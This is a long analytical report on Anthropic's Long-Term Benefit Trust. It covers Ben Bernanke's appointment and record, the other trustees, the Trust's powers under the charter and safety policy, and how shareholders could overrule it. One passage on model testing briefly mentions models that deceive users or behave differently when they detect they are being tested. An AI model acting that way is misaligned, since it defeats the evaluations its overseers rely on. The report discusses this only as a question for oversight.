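An independent central bank sets interest rates without taking orders from elected politicians. Politicians may want low rates before an election, even if inflation follows after the vote. When people expect this, they raise prices and wages in advance, so the country can get the inflation without a lasting gain in jobs.

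Bernanke set out this argument in a speech in Tokyo in May 2010. He argued that elected politicians should choose a central bank's goals and the bank should decide how to reach them. He also said that independence obliges a central bank to explain itself to the public. In 2019, after leaving office, he and three other former chairs published an article calling for an independent Fed. In 2025 he joined other former officials in asking the Supreme Court to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom President Trump had tried to dismiss, stay in her post.

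Anthropic's Trust rests on similar reasoning, except that the people who want quick results are shareholders rather than politicians. Like central bankers, the trustees work towards a goal set by someone else.

The Fed and the Trust have very different powers, however. As Fed chair, Bernanke had only one of twelve votes on interest rates when every seat was filled, but the committee's decisions took effect directly. The Fed could also create money, lend in an emergency and inspect banks, and it employed several hundred economists. The trustees choose directors and give advice, which Anthropic's leaders can reject.

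A trustee's formal role is therefore closer to that of the president and senators who choose the Fed's governors than to that of a Fed chair. Bernanke has been through that process as a nominee. President Bush appointed him chair, President Obama reappointed him, and in January 2010 the Senate confirmed him for a second term by 70 votes to 30, over strong opposition.

The Fed also had different protections from the Trust. When Bernanke was chair, Fed governors served terms of up to 14 years, and the law let a president remove them only for cause. The Fed covered its costs from its own earnings, so Congress could not pressure it through the annual budget. It also answered to the public in ways the Trust does not. Bernanke had to testify before Congress twice a year, and the Fed released full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. His experience could help the trustees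 see which of these protections they lack, but it cannot provide them.

### His review of the Bank of England

Bernanke has also examined another institution from outside. In July 2023 the Bank of England asked him to review its forecasting after it badly underestimated the rise in British inflation. He published his report, with 12 recommendations, in April 2024.

Bernanke compared the Bank of England's forecasting record with those of six other central banks. The Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had the others', and he did not single it out for criticism. He was more critical of how the Bank produced its forecasts. Its software was out of date, its main economic model had serious weaknesses, and manual work left staff less time for analysis.

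He advised the Bank to replace these systems and to study its past errors routinely. He also advised it to replace its fan charts, which are shaded graphs of the range of possible outcomes, with alternative scenarios that would show the public what the Bank might do if its main forecast turned out to be wrong. He deferred the contentious question of whether the Bank should publish its own forecast of interest rates.

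Bernanke's review of the Bank of England's forecasting is useful evidence of how he might work as a trustee. He separated errors caused by bad luck from those caused by poor methods, and looked for faults in the forecasting process. Anthropic also makes highly uncertain forecasts about what its models will be able to do and how dangerous they will be, and a trustee could ask how it checks those forecasts against what later happens. But Bernanke did the review under favourable conditions. The Bank had invited him, gave him access and had promised to respond, and he had worked on economic forecasts for decades.

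### What he has said about AI and productivity

Bernanke has been generally optimistic about technology. In a graduation speech in May 2013, he disagreed with some economists' view that the great age of innovation was over, arguing that more people than ever were doing research and that the rewards for success were larger. He said little about how those rewards might be shared.

He has been less consistent about AI and jobs, at least according to second-hand accounts in a July 2026 column by the Chinese outlet 字母榜 (Zimubang). In 2019 he apparently thought AI differed from earlier inventions because it might replace some highly skilled workers, including surgeons. He was more reassuring in a 2023 interview with the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, where he compared worries about AI with the anger of English textile workers who smashed mechanical looms, and observed that centuries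 of technical progress had not produced mass unemployment.

The two positions are compatible, since a technology can destroy some skilled jobs without raising unemployment for long. They put him somewhere between Dario Amodei's warnings and the calmer findings of Anthropic's economists. Neither remark, as reported, includes an estimate of how much AI will raise productivity or how many people will lose work. He is not known for research on AI, so his contribution to Anthropic's economic research will have to come from his general knowledge of economies.

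### His work for Citadel and Pimco

Bernanke began advising Citadel and Pimco about 15 months after leaving the Fed. Citadel paid him an annual fee but no bonus or stake in the firm, according to IOL's *Ben Bernanke joins Citadel hedge fund*. He said he would advise only these two financial firms and remain full time at Brookings, according to Daily Sabah's *Pimco hires Bernanke as senior adviser* (2015).

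Bernanke said at the time that he saw no conflict of interest because the Fed did not regulate Citadel, Fortune reported. The Independent replied that the Fed's interest rate decisions affect hedge funds whether or not it regulates them, though it thought it absurd to suggest that his successor would leak those decisions to him. The Week's *Why Ben Bernanke's new PIMCO gig is so troubling* expressed less concern about corruption than about how few people outside the wealthiest circles Fed officials listened to. Some of Pimco's competitors had already complained while Bernanke was in office that the Fed was too close to the firm.

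His main role at Pimco has ended. Pimco (2025) announced in March 2025 that he was retiring after ten years as chair of its Global Advisory Board, and former British prime minister Gordon Brown took over. The firm did not say whether he also left his separate post as senior adviser, which he had accepted in 2015.

Public sources don't make clear whether he still advises Citadel. His Brookings profile listed no role at a financial firm in August 2026, but it also left out his decade at Pimco, so it is weak evidence that he has left Citadel. Anthropic disclosed no conflict of interest when it announced his appointment, and neither Quartz nor The Next Web alleged one.

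A continuing role at Citadel would not break Anthropic's rule against trustees having a financial stake in the company, but it would still matter because the Trust is entitled to advance notice of some major corporate actions, and an investor could profit from knowing about them early. Even if Bernanke shared nothing, investors would have reason to ask how he kept the two jobs apart. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing a list of each trustee's paid outside work.

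### What his record does not cover

Published accounts of Bernanke's career show little experience of choosing company directors, which is the trustees' main formal power. Brookings lists no seat on a company's board, although it mentions two terms on the school board of Montgomery Township, New Jersey. He had to judge people when he chaired an economics department and ran a very large public institution, but that is different from deciding whether directors are supervising a chief executive properly.

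The larger gap in Bernanke's record is technical. Before Anthropic releases a powerful model, its researchers test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives its users. Somebody then has to judge whether the tests were hard enough and whether the model behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested. Nothing in Bernanke's research or his time at the Fed prepared him to make those judgments himself.

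Anthropic has said it wants this expertise on the Trust. Its prospectus describes trustees with knowledge of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, a list that does not include economics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". 字母榜 wrote that the lack of AI specialists among the trustees made sense because the effects of AI were spreading into employment, security and public health.

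At the Fed, Bernanke relied on examiners to inspect banks and could send them back with more questions. He can do something similar as a trustee only if he has technical advisers whose jobs do not depend on Anthropic's managers, and if the company lets them see its test results.

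## Who are the other trustees, and how are they chosen?

Bernanke serves alongside three other trustees, and the Trust has room for one more. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October 2026.

### How the trustees choose a new member

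Anthropic picked the first five trustees in 2023, after what it said was a year of searching and interviewing. Serving trustees have chosen every new trustee since, as Morley and colleagues had explained they would. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the article in which Anthropic introduced the trust publicly, said only that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

Outsiders knew little more than this until the stock market listing. In October 2026 loops pointed out that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, which might contain further rules about selection. Anthropic set out the procedure in its final prospectus the following month:

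1. The Trust has five positions, and the trustees fill any that fall empty.
2. Before they appoint someone, the trustees give advance notice to a committee of Anthropic's board.
3. The sitting trustees vote, and a candidate needs a majority of them.
4. The new trustee serves for one year and may then serve any number of further one-year terms.

Because the rule counts only sitting trustees, each vote carries more weight when seats are empty. The Trust had three trustees when it chose Bernanke, so two votes were enough. With four trustees, a candidate needs three votes, so a two-two split is not enough.

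In the second step, the board committee can object, but the trustees still make the decision. The rule is stricter for one of the four directors the Trust appoints to Anthropic's board, whose appointment requires a board committee's consent.

Anthropic also has an informal say. When it announced Fontaine, Cuéllar and Bernanke, it wrote each time that trustees choose new members "in consultation with" the company, but it has not explained what the consultation involves. The trustees might tell Anthropic's leaders about a choice they have already made, or they might ask the leaders to suggest names, which would give management much more influence.

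Quartz left out the consultation, which is an easy mistake to make. Anthropic had written that the trustees "are independent of the company's management and investors", which refers to their position once they are in office. In the next sentence, the company described how trustees are chosen and mentioned the consultation.

The trustees elect new members themselves, which makes the trust hard for outsiders to take control of. An investor could not use a large stake in Anthropic to vote in a friendly trustee. But outsiders also cannot bring in new members, and Anthropic's original choices still matter because Shah, whom the company picked in 2023, has been a trustee during every later appointment.

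Under the one-year rule, Bernanke's first term should end in July 2027, though he could stay much longer. One-year terms are much shorter than those of Fed governors. They let the Trust quickly drop a trustee who is not doing the work. But a trustee who annoys colleagues may not last long either, and outsiders might never learn why.

### Nine trustees in three years

Nine people had served on the Trust by November 2026, and five of them had left.

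| Trustee | Field | Joined | Left | Stated reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | National security and technology policy; head of the RAND Corporation | 2023 | December 2023 | To avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety research; founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 | To become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
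| Kanika Bahl | Global health and poverty; head of the charity Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Zachary Robinson | Charity leadership; head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 | Still serving | – |
| Richard Fontaine | National security and foreign policy | June 2025 | Still serving | – |
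| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law, government and international affairs | January 2026 | August 2026 | To become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics and central banking | July 2026 | Still serving | – |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics and astronomy | October 2026 | Still serving | – |

The date for Fontaine comes from Longterm Wiki (2026), an online reference site, and the reasons for leaving are those that Anthropic gave at the time. Anthropic gave the least explanation for Bahl and Robinson. When it announced Cuéllar's appointment in January, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the two "have concluded their terms as Trustees". Both had joined at the founding, so if the one-year rule applied from the start, their terms had already been renewed at least twice. Anthropic did not say whether they wanted to leave or the other trustees had declined to keep them. In their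 parting statements, Bahl praised the seriousness with which Anthropic's leaders approached safety, and Robinson said their commitment to it had endured as the company grew.

The Trust has not had all five members since Matheny left in December 2023. It had only three for more than a year after Christiano's departure, and again for most of the first half of 2026 and from August to October. During those periods, two trustees could have decided who joined.

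### Why Cuéllar left

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was still a trustee when Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment on 9 July. He left on 4 August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, Dastin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. Press reports in the autumn no longer listed him as a trustee. In his new role, he reports to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and manages the company's relations with the US government and with other countries where it is expanding.

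Anthropic had good reasons to want Cuéllar. The Pentagon had blacklisted its technology after a dispute over military uses, and the Trump administration had temporarily stopped it from selling its two most powerful models to foreigners. Cuéllar had been a California Supreme Court justice and a special assistant in Barack Obama's White House, and until July he had led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. A spokesperson described him to Dastin as a consensus builder, and his friend Oren Cass, a conservative policy thinker, expected him to be "open-minded" about the administration's positions.

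Cuéllar's move is still awkward for the Trust. Trustees choose most of the directors, who oversee Anthropic's executives, and he went straight from trustee to executive. Bernanke, by comparison, waited about 15 months after leaving the Fed before he advised Citadel. A senior job at Anthropic can be worth far more than a trustee's fee, so a trustee who hopes for one has a reason to stay on good terms with management, and the ban on owning shares does not cover that incentive.

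There is no sign that Cuéllar acted on such a hope. In January, Anthropic said that he planned to return to Stanford University in July to run a research centre and a scholarship programme, so the idea of joining the company may have come late. Published reports do not give the date the talks began or show whether he stopped voting as a trustee during them. The dates matter because the Trust made two important choices during his seven months. It put Vas Narasimhan on Anthropic's board in April and appointed Bernanke in July, less than four weeks before Cuéllar left. Requiring a gap between serving on the Trust and working for Anthropic would remove the doubt in future.

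### Christopher Stubbs and the empty fifth place

After Cuéllar left, the Trust had two places to fill. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it filled one on 21 October by appointing Stubbs, its first physicist. Stubbs belonged to one of the teams that discovered in the 1990s that the universe is expanding ever faster, and he was the first project scientist for what became the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. He was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024. He is a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology.

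Shah praised Stubbs's experience running large scientific projects across universities, government and the national laboratories. Daniela Amodei said Stubbs had followed the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". That would be a useful habit in a trustee, since the people who build Anthropic's models will often be the ones briefing the Trust about them.

Stubbs had also dealt with Anthropic as a customer of the company. Until the beginning of October he was the senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, and he helped its members get access to Claude and other leading models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). His successor, the astronomer Douglas Finkbeiner, had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic. Stubbs gave up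 the adviser's job less than three weeks before he joined the Trust, but he stayed on the faculty's committee on generative AI. His seat there would become a conflict of interest if the committee helped decide which companies' models Harvard pays for, though it is not a financial interest in Anthropic.

One seat was still empty when Stubbs joined. Anthropic's news list, *Announcements*, records no new trustee between 28 October and 10 November, when the company began presenting its shares to investors.

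### Does the Trust need AI safety experts?

On the cover of its October prospectus, Anthropic listed AI safety first among the four fields in which it intends trustees to have expertise. AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them or the systems pursue aims their makers did not intend.

The current members are strong in the other three, which are national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Bernanke made economic policy, and Shah runs a large nonprofit. None of the four has made a career in AI safety. Stubbs comes closest to the technical side, since he uses AI tools in his research every day and, according to Kahn, has written about how to keep results reproducible when a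 model can answer the same question differently each time. But that problem concerns the reliability of science and has little to do with whether a model might help someone build a weapon or deceive its testers.

In July, Anthropic described the trustees more accurately, saying their collective experience covered global health, national security, law, policy and economics, without mentioning AI safety. By the time of the prospectus, the Trust had lost a lawyer and gained a physicist, which does little to explain why AI safety was now listed first. The prospectus wording describes an intention and does not promise that every field will have a trustee, but an investor who read the cover could reasonably expect at least one specialist in the first field listed.

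Two days after Anthropic filed the prospectus, Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complained that the Trust is a governance body and not a safety body. He thought this mattered because he expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left. The founders have worked on AI for many years and can judge a technical warning for themselves. If they leave, the trustees will have to rely more on the judgment of the directors they have chosen.

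Safety specialists were a minority on the Trust from the start. The list of trustees therefore only partly supports the stronger criticism some people make, that the Trust has turned from a body of AI safety experts into one of governance experts. Christiano was the only founding trustee whose main work was technical AI safety. He was the lead author of a 2017 paper that helped establish the now-standard method of training AI systems on people's judgments about which of two results is better. Matheny knew the subject from the policy side. The other three founding trustees led charities. Robinson's organisation belongs to the effective altruism movement, which has put a great deal of money into AI safety, but he was not a researcher in the field. Mowshowitz himself wrote that the Trust "continues to look like" a governance body, which fits the record better than the claim that it became one.

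Christiano was the Trust's only technical safety researcher, and it has not appointed another since he left. It has made four appointments since then, each from a different field. Four such choices suggest that the trustees were looking for other expertise. Anthropic gave a similar explanation when it announced Fontaine's appointment, writing that the Trust's membership reflected a belief that AI would reshape global health, international security and "the basic functioning of democratic institutions".

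The departures also suggest that people who understand AI well are hard to keep as trustees, because they are in demand and many of the jobs open to them would conflict with a place on the Trust. The three trustees with the most direct experience of AI's dangers or its regulation all left because of other work on AI. Matheny's institute worked on AI policy, the government wanted Christiano to test AI models, and Anthropic itself hired Cuéllar. Cuéllar was not a safety researcher, but he had helped lead a study that informed a 2025 California law requiring large AI developers to report safety incidents.

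Supporters of the current membership can answer that trustees do not need to assess models themselves, because they choose directors and can ask specialists for advice. This fairly describes most of their work, but to choose directors who will supervise a dangerous technology, trustees have to recognise which candidates understand it. The Trust also receives advance notice of certain steps, and loops mentioned the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as one of them. To use such a notice, the trustees would have to work out quickly whether the transfer was dangerous, with help from advisers who do not depend on Anthropic.

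There is also a good case for choosing trustees from different fields. Several of Anthropic's hardest decisions in 2026 were not about the technical safety of its models. When the company argued with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, Fontaine's knowledge of the Defense Department would have been more useful than Christiano's knowledge of training models. Specialists can also share the assumptions of their field, and a group of only safety researchers might be slow to notice economic or political harm.

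That is an argument for a mixed group, though, which could include one AI safety researcher. The trustees have an empty seat, so they could appoint one without losing any of their present range. They would need three of their four votes and a candidate who does not depend on Anthropic or its competitors for work. Finding that candidate may be harder than getting the votes, since much of the research on the safety of the most advanced models is done inside the companies that build them, and many outside researchers rely on those companies for access.

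## What can the trustees do, and what have they done?

The trustees' strongest power is to elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic must also warn them before it takes certain major steps, and its safety policy requires their approval for a few decisions. Their role in everything else is only advisory.

### The Trust's powers

| Power | Where it comes from | Binding or advisory |
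|---|---|---|
| Elect and remove three directors | Company charter | Binding |
| Choose or remove a fourth director | Company charter | Binding only if a board committee consents |
| Choose new trustees | The Trust's own rules | Binding, after notice to a board committee |
| Receive advance notice of certain major actions | Company charter | Anthropic must give notice, but this is only a right to information |
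| Advise the board and the company's leaders | The Trust's general role | Advisory |
| Receive regular safety briefings and reports on the risks of Anthropic's models | Safety policy | Anthropic must provide them, but this is only a right to information |
| Approve a risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with other AI developers | Safety policy | Binding while the policy stands |
| Request an outside review of a risk report | Safety policy | Binding while the policy stands |
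| Approve the choice of outside reviewers | Safety policy | Binding while the policy stands |
| Comment on changes to the safety policy | Safety policy | Advisory |

The Trust can vote only on the four Class T directors. Anthropic said on the cover of its prospectus that Class T stock has no vote on other matters put to shareholders generally. The trustees therefore cannot vote on the three directors whom shareholders elect, two of whom are Dario and Daniela Amodei.

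The right to advance notice dates from 2023, when Anthropic described it as covering actions that could "significantly alter the corporation or its business". In the pre-listing charter, loops found that notice was required before a sufficiently capable model was transferred or a majority of the shares changed hands. The purpose, loops presumed, was to let the trustees stop such a step through the directors they had elected. If so, the notice is useful only if it arrives early enough for those directors to act.

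The trustees' broadest role is to give advice. When it announced Cuéllar's appointment, Anthropic wrote that the Trust advises the board and the company's leaders on how to "maximize the benefits of advanced AI and mitigate its risks". Kahn reported that this includes advice on major decisions, especially those that involve AI's dangers or its effects on society. Anthropic's leaders do not have to follow this advice, but they have more reason to listen to the trustees than to an ordinary consultant, because the trustees can replace directors who repeatedly ignore them.

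### The Trust's role in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary set of rules for managing the risk that its models contribute to a catastrophe. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, the day before Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment. The policy gives the trustees a larger role in safety decisions than the charter does.

Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses how dangerous the company's models could be and how well its protections work, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The company's experts write a draft and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is good enough and whether any plans to develop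 or release models should go ahead. They must then send the report, their decisions and the internal criticism to the board and the Trust, but they don't have to do so before deciding.

The trustees therefore usually receive a Risk Report after the company's leaders have made up their minds. The policy also requires Anthropic to brief them regularly on how it trains its models, tests of what the models can do, and its protections. If these briefings are frequent and frank enough, they could give the trustees an earlier chance to object.

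The trustees must give their approval in one case. Suppose Anthropic found that a new model could seriously help people carry out cyberattacks, but argued that the model added little to the already high danger from AI because competitors' models gave attackers nearly as much help. The policy calls this argument a marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

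This rule covers a likely temptation, since almost any developer can argue that somebody else would release a similar model anyway. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a "major role". If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide that it did not, the trustees may never get a vote. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, called the approval rules "substantive safeguards" but asked who makes sure that Anthropic obtains the approvals before it proceeds, and how management, the board and the Trust would settle a disagreement.

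The rule also applies to Risk Reports, not each new model. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between two reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require the Trust to approve the analysis.

### Outside reviewers

The trustees can ask for an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, and Anthropic must arrange one. The trustees must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. Reviewers must have experience in testing AI models for dangerous abilities and no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic must show them the full report, except for anything it is legally required to withhold.

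An outside review could give Bernanke the independent technical advice he needs, without requiring the Trust to hire its own laboratory.

The trustees might wait more than five weeks for an independent opinion on a decision that the chief executive has already made. Anthropic has up to a week after sending a Risk Report to the board and the Trust to share it with outside reviewers, and it asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic wrote that it would try to move towards finishing these reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, but it has not promised to do so.

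An outside review is required when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. To count as highly capable, a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or there must be signs that AI is dramatically speeding up AI research. The Trust can decide by itself that the public version leaves out too much, even if the board and the chief executive disagree, but it can't decide by itself that a model is highly capable.

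Anthropic (2026) added the right to request reviews, the right to approve reviewers and the duty to hold regular briefings on 29 April 2026, about ten weeks before Bernanke joined. It could also remove these powers without the trustees' consent. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust's influence over the board protects these powers, since a director who voted to remove them would risk losing their seat.

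### Can the Trust stop a company decision?

Theo Francis wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the Trust had the authority to block important decisions (published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, 2026). That would make it much more powerful than a body that only elects directors and gives advice.

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" about powerful AI. The trustees have a right to advance notice, so they can learn of an action before it happens, but they have to rely on directors to prevent it.

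Francis's claim is partly true, however. If a Risk Report depends heavily on comparisons with other developers, the trustees could refuse to approve it and hold up the plans that rest on it. loops found another veto in the pre-listing charter, which required the Trust's consent to convert its special stock into ordinary shares. That veto protected the Trust's position but did not cover the company's products, and shareholders have other ways to limit the Trust.

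The article appeared on 22 October 2026, four days before Anthropic filed the trust agreement and its proposed new charter with its prospectus. Francis noted that the Trust's rules had not been disclosed. Readers can now check the claim against those documents. Sharma and Zinner, who wrote after the filing, described the Trust's main power as the right to elect a majority of the board.

### What would happen if the trustees opposed a release

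Anthropic decides case by case whether to release a model. Sharma reported that, before each release, a specialist team at the company examines whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. Depending on the findings, the company may delay the release, limit who can use the model or keep it from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee this work.

Suppose that Anthropic's leaders decide to release a model and the trustees think it is too dangerous. Comparisons with other developers played no major role in the decision, so the trustees have no right to approve the Risk Report. They would have to work through the board:

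1. **The trustees agree to object.** Any trustee can raise a concern, but the Trust votes its stock as a unit. If votes on directors follow the same majority rule as votes on new trustees, three of the four would have to agree. This could take days if they already know about the model.
2. **The board considers the objection.** With all seven seats filled and every director voting, it takes four votes to stop the release. If the three directors elected by shareholders support it, all four Class T directors must oppose it. The board could meet within days, but it might ask for more tests first.
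3. **The trustees replace directors who support the release.** They can replace three of the four Class T directors on their own authority. They need a board committee's consent to replace the fourth. This could take days if they have candidates ready, or months if they have to search for them.
4. **The new majority acts.** Four of the seven directors could order the chief executive to delay the release, or dismiss him and appoint someone else. A vote could take place as soon as the new directors had joined.

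The whole process might take as little as a week or two if the trustees have already agreed on replacements, and if those people are ready to join a divided board and dismiss one of the best-known executives in the industry. Several months is more realistic. Anthropic spent a year searching for the first trustees, and the Trust left a board seat empty for more than four months in 2026. The company could release the model long before the process ended. It could withdraw the model later, but it could not undo any harm the model had already caused.

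The third step is the weakest. Suppose the fourth Class T director supports the release, but the board committee, which the founders will probably control, won't let the trustees replace that person. Even if the trustees replaced the other three, they would control only three of the seven votes. They would need to persuade the fourth director or one of the shareholders' directors, who include the chief executive and his sister.

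If management is determined to oppose them, the trustees can be sure of only three votes, which is not a majority. Their right to choose four directors still matters a great deal, because the fourth may well agree with the other three.

With one of the Trust's seats vacant, the board has six directors, so the Trust's directors and the shareholders' directors could tie three to three. Under the old charter, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as loops noted. Dario Amodei could therefore have decided a tied vote on releasing a model, but probably not one on his own dismissal.

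In that situation, the trustees' quickest move would be to fill the empty seat. If that seat were one of the three they alone control, the new director could give them a fourth vote without their having to remove anyone.

The trustees could not give their new directors orders, so a new director might study the evidence and decide the release was safe. Even if the board dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, he could remain a director, since the trustees have no power over his seat.

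### The directors the Trust has elected

The Trust has chosen four directors since 2023. None has made a career in AI safety research.

| Director | Background | Joined the board | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | Resigned in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | Former official in the Trump White House | February 2026 | Member of the safety and risk committee |
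| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | April 2026 | Member of the safety and risk committee |

Anthropic did not always make clear what part the Trust played in these choices. When it announced Liddell's appointment, it did not say who had chosen him. Because the shareholders' directors filled all the other seats, loops concluded that the Trust had chosen him.

The current three hold important positions. According to a Reuters article carried by KSL, Narasimhan and Liddell made up the safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. Trustees worried about a model could therefore take their concerns to two directors the Trust had elected, whose job included overseeing safety. Hastings, as lead independent director, is the most senior board member from outside management.

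Bernanke had no vote on these four directors, because they all joined the board before he became a trustee. Shah is the only current trustee who has served for as long as the Trust has been electing directors. Fontaine joined before the Trust elected Liddell and Narasimhan. The first director Bernanke helps elect will therefore be better evidence of how he uses his vote than anything he has done as a trustee so far.

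### Seats the Trust left empty

The Trust has often filled fewer board seats than it had the right to fill. Anthropic expected the Trust's forerunner to elect its first director in 2023, but Kreps did not join the board until May 2024. In 2026 the Trust had its full four directors for only a few weeks, between Narasimhan's arrival in April and Kreps's resignation in May.

Kreps announced his resignation after what he called "two exciting years". loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest, which would explain why he left but not why the trustees took so long to replace him. In early October, loops wrote that the Trust "should really get on filling that vacant seat". Reuters named no fourth Class T director when it described the prospectus at the end of that month.

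The delay may be excusable because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a new director would have faced unusually close scrutiny, and because the Trust had only three members between August and October. But neither the trustees nor Anthropic gave these reasons in the published accounts, and the Trust still managed to appoint two trustees after Kreps left.

Anthropic may also have limited the Trust's choices. loops noticed that the charter before the listing referred to a separate voting agreement, which was not public in early October. That agreement might have required the Trust to choose directors in a particular way. loops had no evidence that it did, and asked Anthropic to publish both the voting agreement and the trust agreement.

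### The Mythos release

The most specific account of the trustees' influence concerns Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking abilities. The Financial Times, citing an unnamed source, reported that the trustees encouraged Anthropic to release Mythos only to a limited group. It also reported that the trustees meet every week.

Weekly meetings would be frequent for a body of this kind, as most company boards meet less than once a month. They would also make the trustees' advice more useful, because the trustees could raise objections while the company's leaders are still deciding.

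The report is weaker evidence that the trustees changed the outcome, because they could have "encouraged" a limited release that Anthropic's leaders already preferred. To know whether their advice mattered, outsiders would need to know what the company planned before the trustees spoke, and whether anyone argued for a wider release. An unnamed source may know these things, but may also have wanted to make the Trust look more active than it was. Readers also learn little about Bernanke from the report, because regulators were already watching Mythos when he was appointed and the trustees probably gave their advice before he joined.

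### What remains private

Anthropic made the Trust's rules public in October 2026 but has disclosed very little about how the trustees use them. It does not publish minutes of their meetings, and outsiders do not know what advice the trustees have given, how often the company followed it, or whether the trustees disagreed with one another.

The trustees have one regular opportunity to address the public, in the *Public Benefit Report* that Anthropic plans to publish every year. The 2026 report assessed Anthropic's progress towards its mission and included a two-page commentary from the Trust (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees could use this space to describe disagreements with the company, although Anthropic publishes the report.

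The safety policy allows some of the trustees' work to stay private too. If they ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, the review can be public or private, so they could have serious doubts about a model without anyone outside the company knowing.

The largest known test of the Trust's advisory role came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. The earlier version committed Anthropic to keeping the risks from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others continued. Its published list of changes does not record whether the trustees supported the rewrite, opposed it or asked for something different.

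There is also no public record of the Trust removing a director. Kreps resigned, and the other three were still on the board in October 2026. The trustees may never have needed to remove anyone, a private warning may have been enough, or they may have been unwilling to use the power. Whether they would use it under pressure is untested.

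## Who can overrule the Trust?

Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that this omission mattered. Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a website that monitored AI companies' safety practices, wrote that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked.

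Stein-Perlman suspected that anyone who read the unpublished trust agreement might see at once that the trustees had no real power. The Trust exists to act against people with enormous sums at stake, which he called "fundamentally a hard task", so its designers could have left it powerless by accident.

### The thresholds before the listing

Stein-Perlman answered part of his own question in June 2024, when he obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. He thought the only important new information was the size of the votes needed to change the Trust's position. The clauses protecting the Trust looked good to him and consistent with a genuine attempt to give it some independence.

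To change those clauses, Anthropic needed the agreement of enough shareholders and at least 75% of the board. The board then had five seats, so 75% meant four directors. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to vote to weaken the Trust.

According to Longterm Wiki, shareholders could at first meet their part of the requirement in two ways. One required a majority of the founders' stock and a majority of the preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy. The other required 75% of the voting power, excluding the Trust's stock and non-voting preferred stock. By November 2025 at the latest, the general requirement had risen to 85%, and the 75% figure applied only to the founders' voting stock.

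With an 85% threshold, shareholders holding just over 15% of the votes could have blocked changes to the Trust. That is a strong protection in a company with many investors, but one or two very large shareholders could also have used it to block a change everyone else wanted.

In early October 2026, loops read the charter then in force and found no clause letting shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required the consent of the trustees and of supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops inferred that any power to dissolve the Trust had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic made public later that month.

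People still cite the 75% and 85% figures, but those applied before the company's listing. They were based on the votes of preferred stock and the founders' old shares, and the new charter divides the votes differently.

### What changed in November 2026

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to give the founders control of slightly more than half of the votes. Palantir, a data analysis company, has a special class of stock that can keep its three founders just below half of the vote even as they sell shares.

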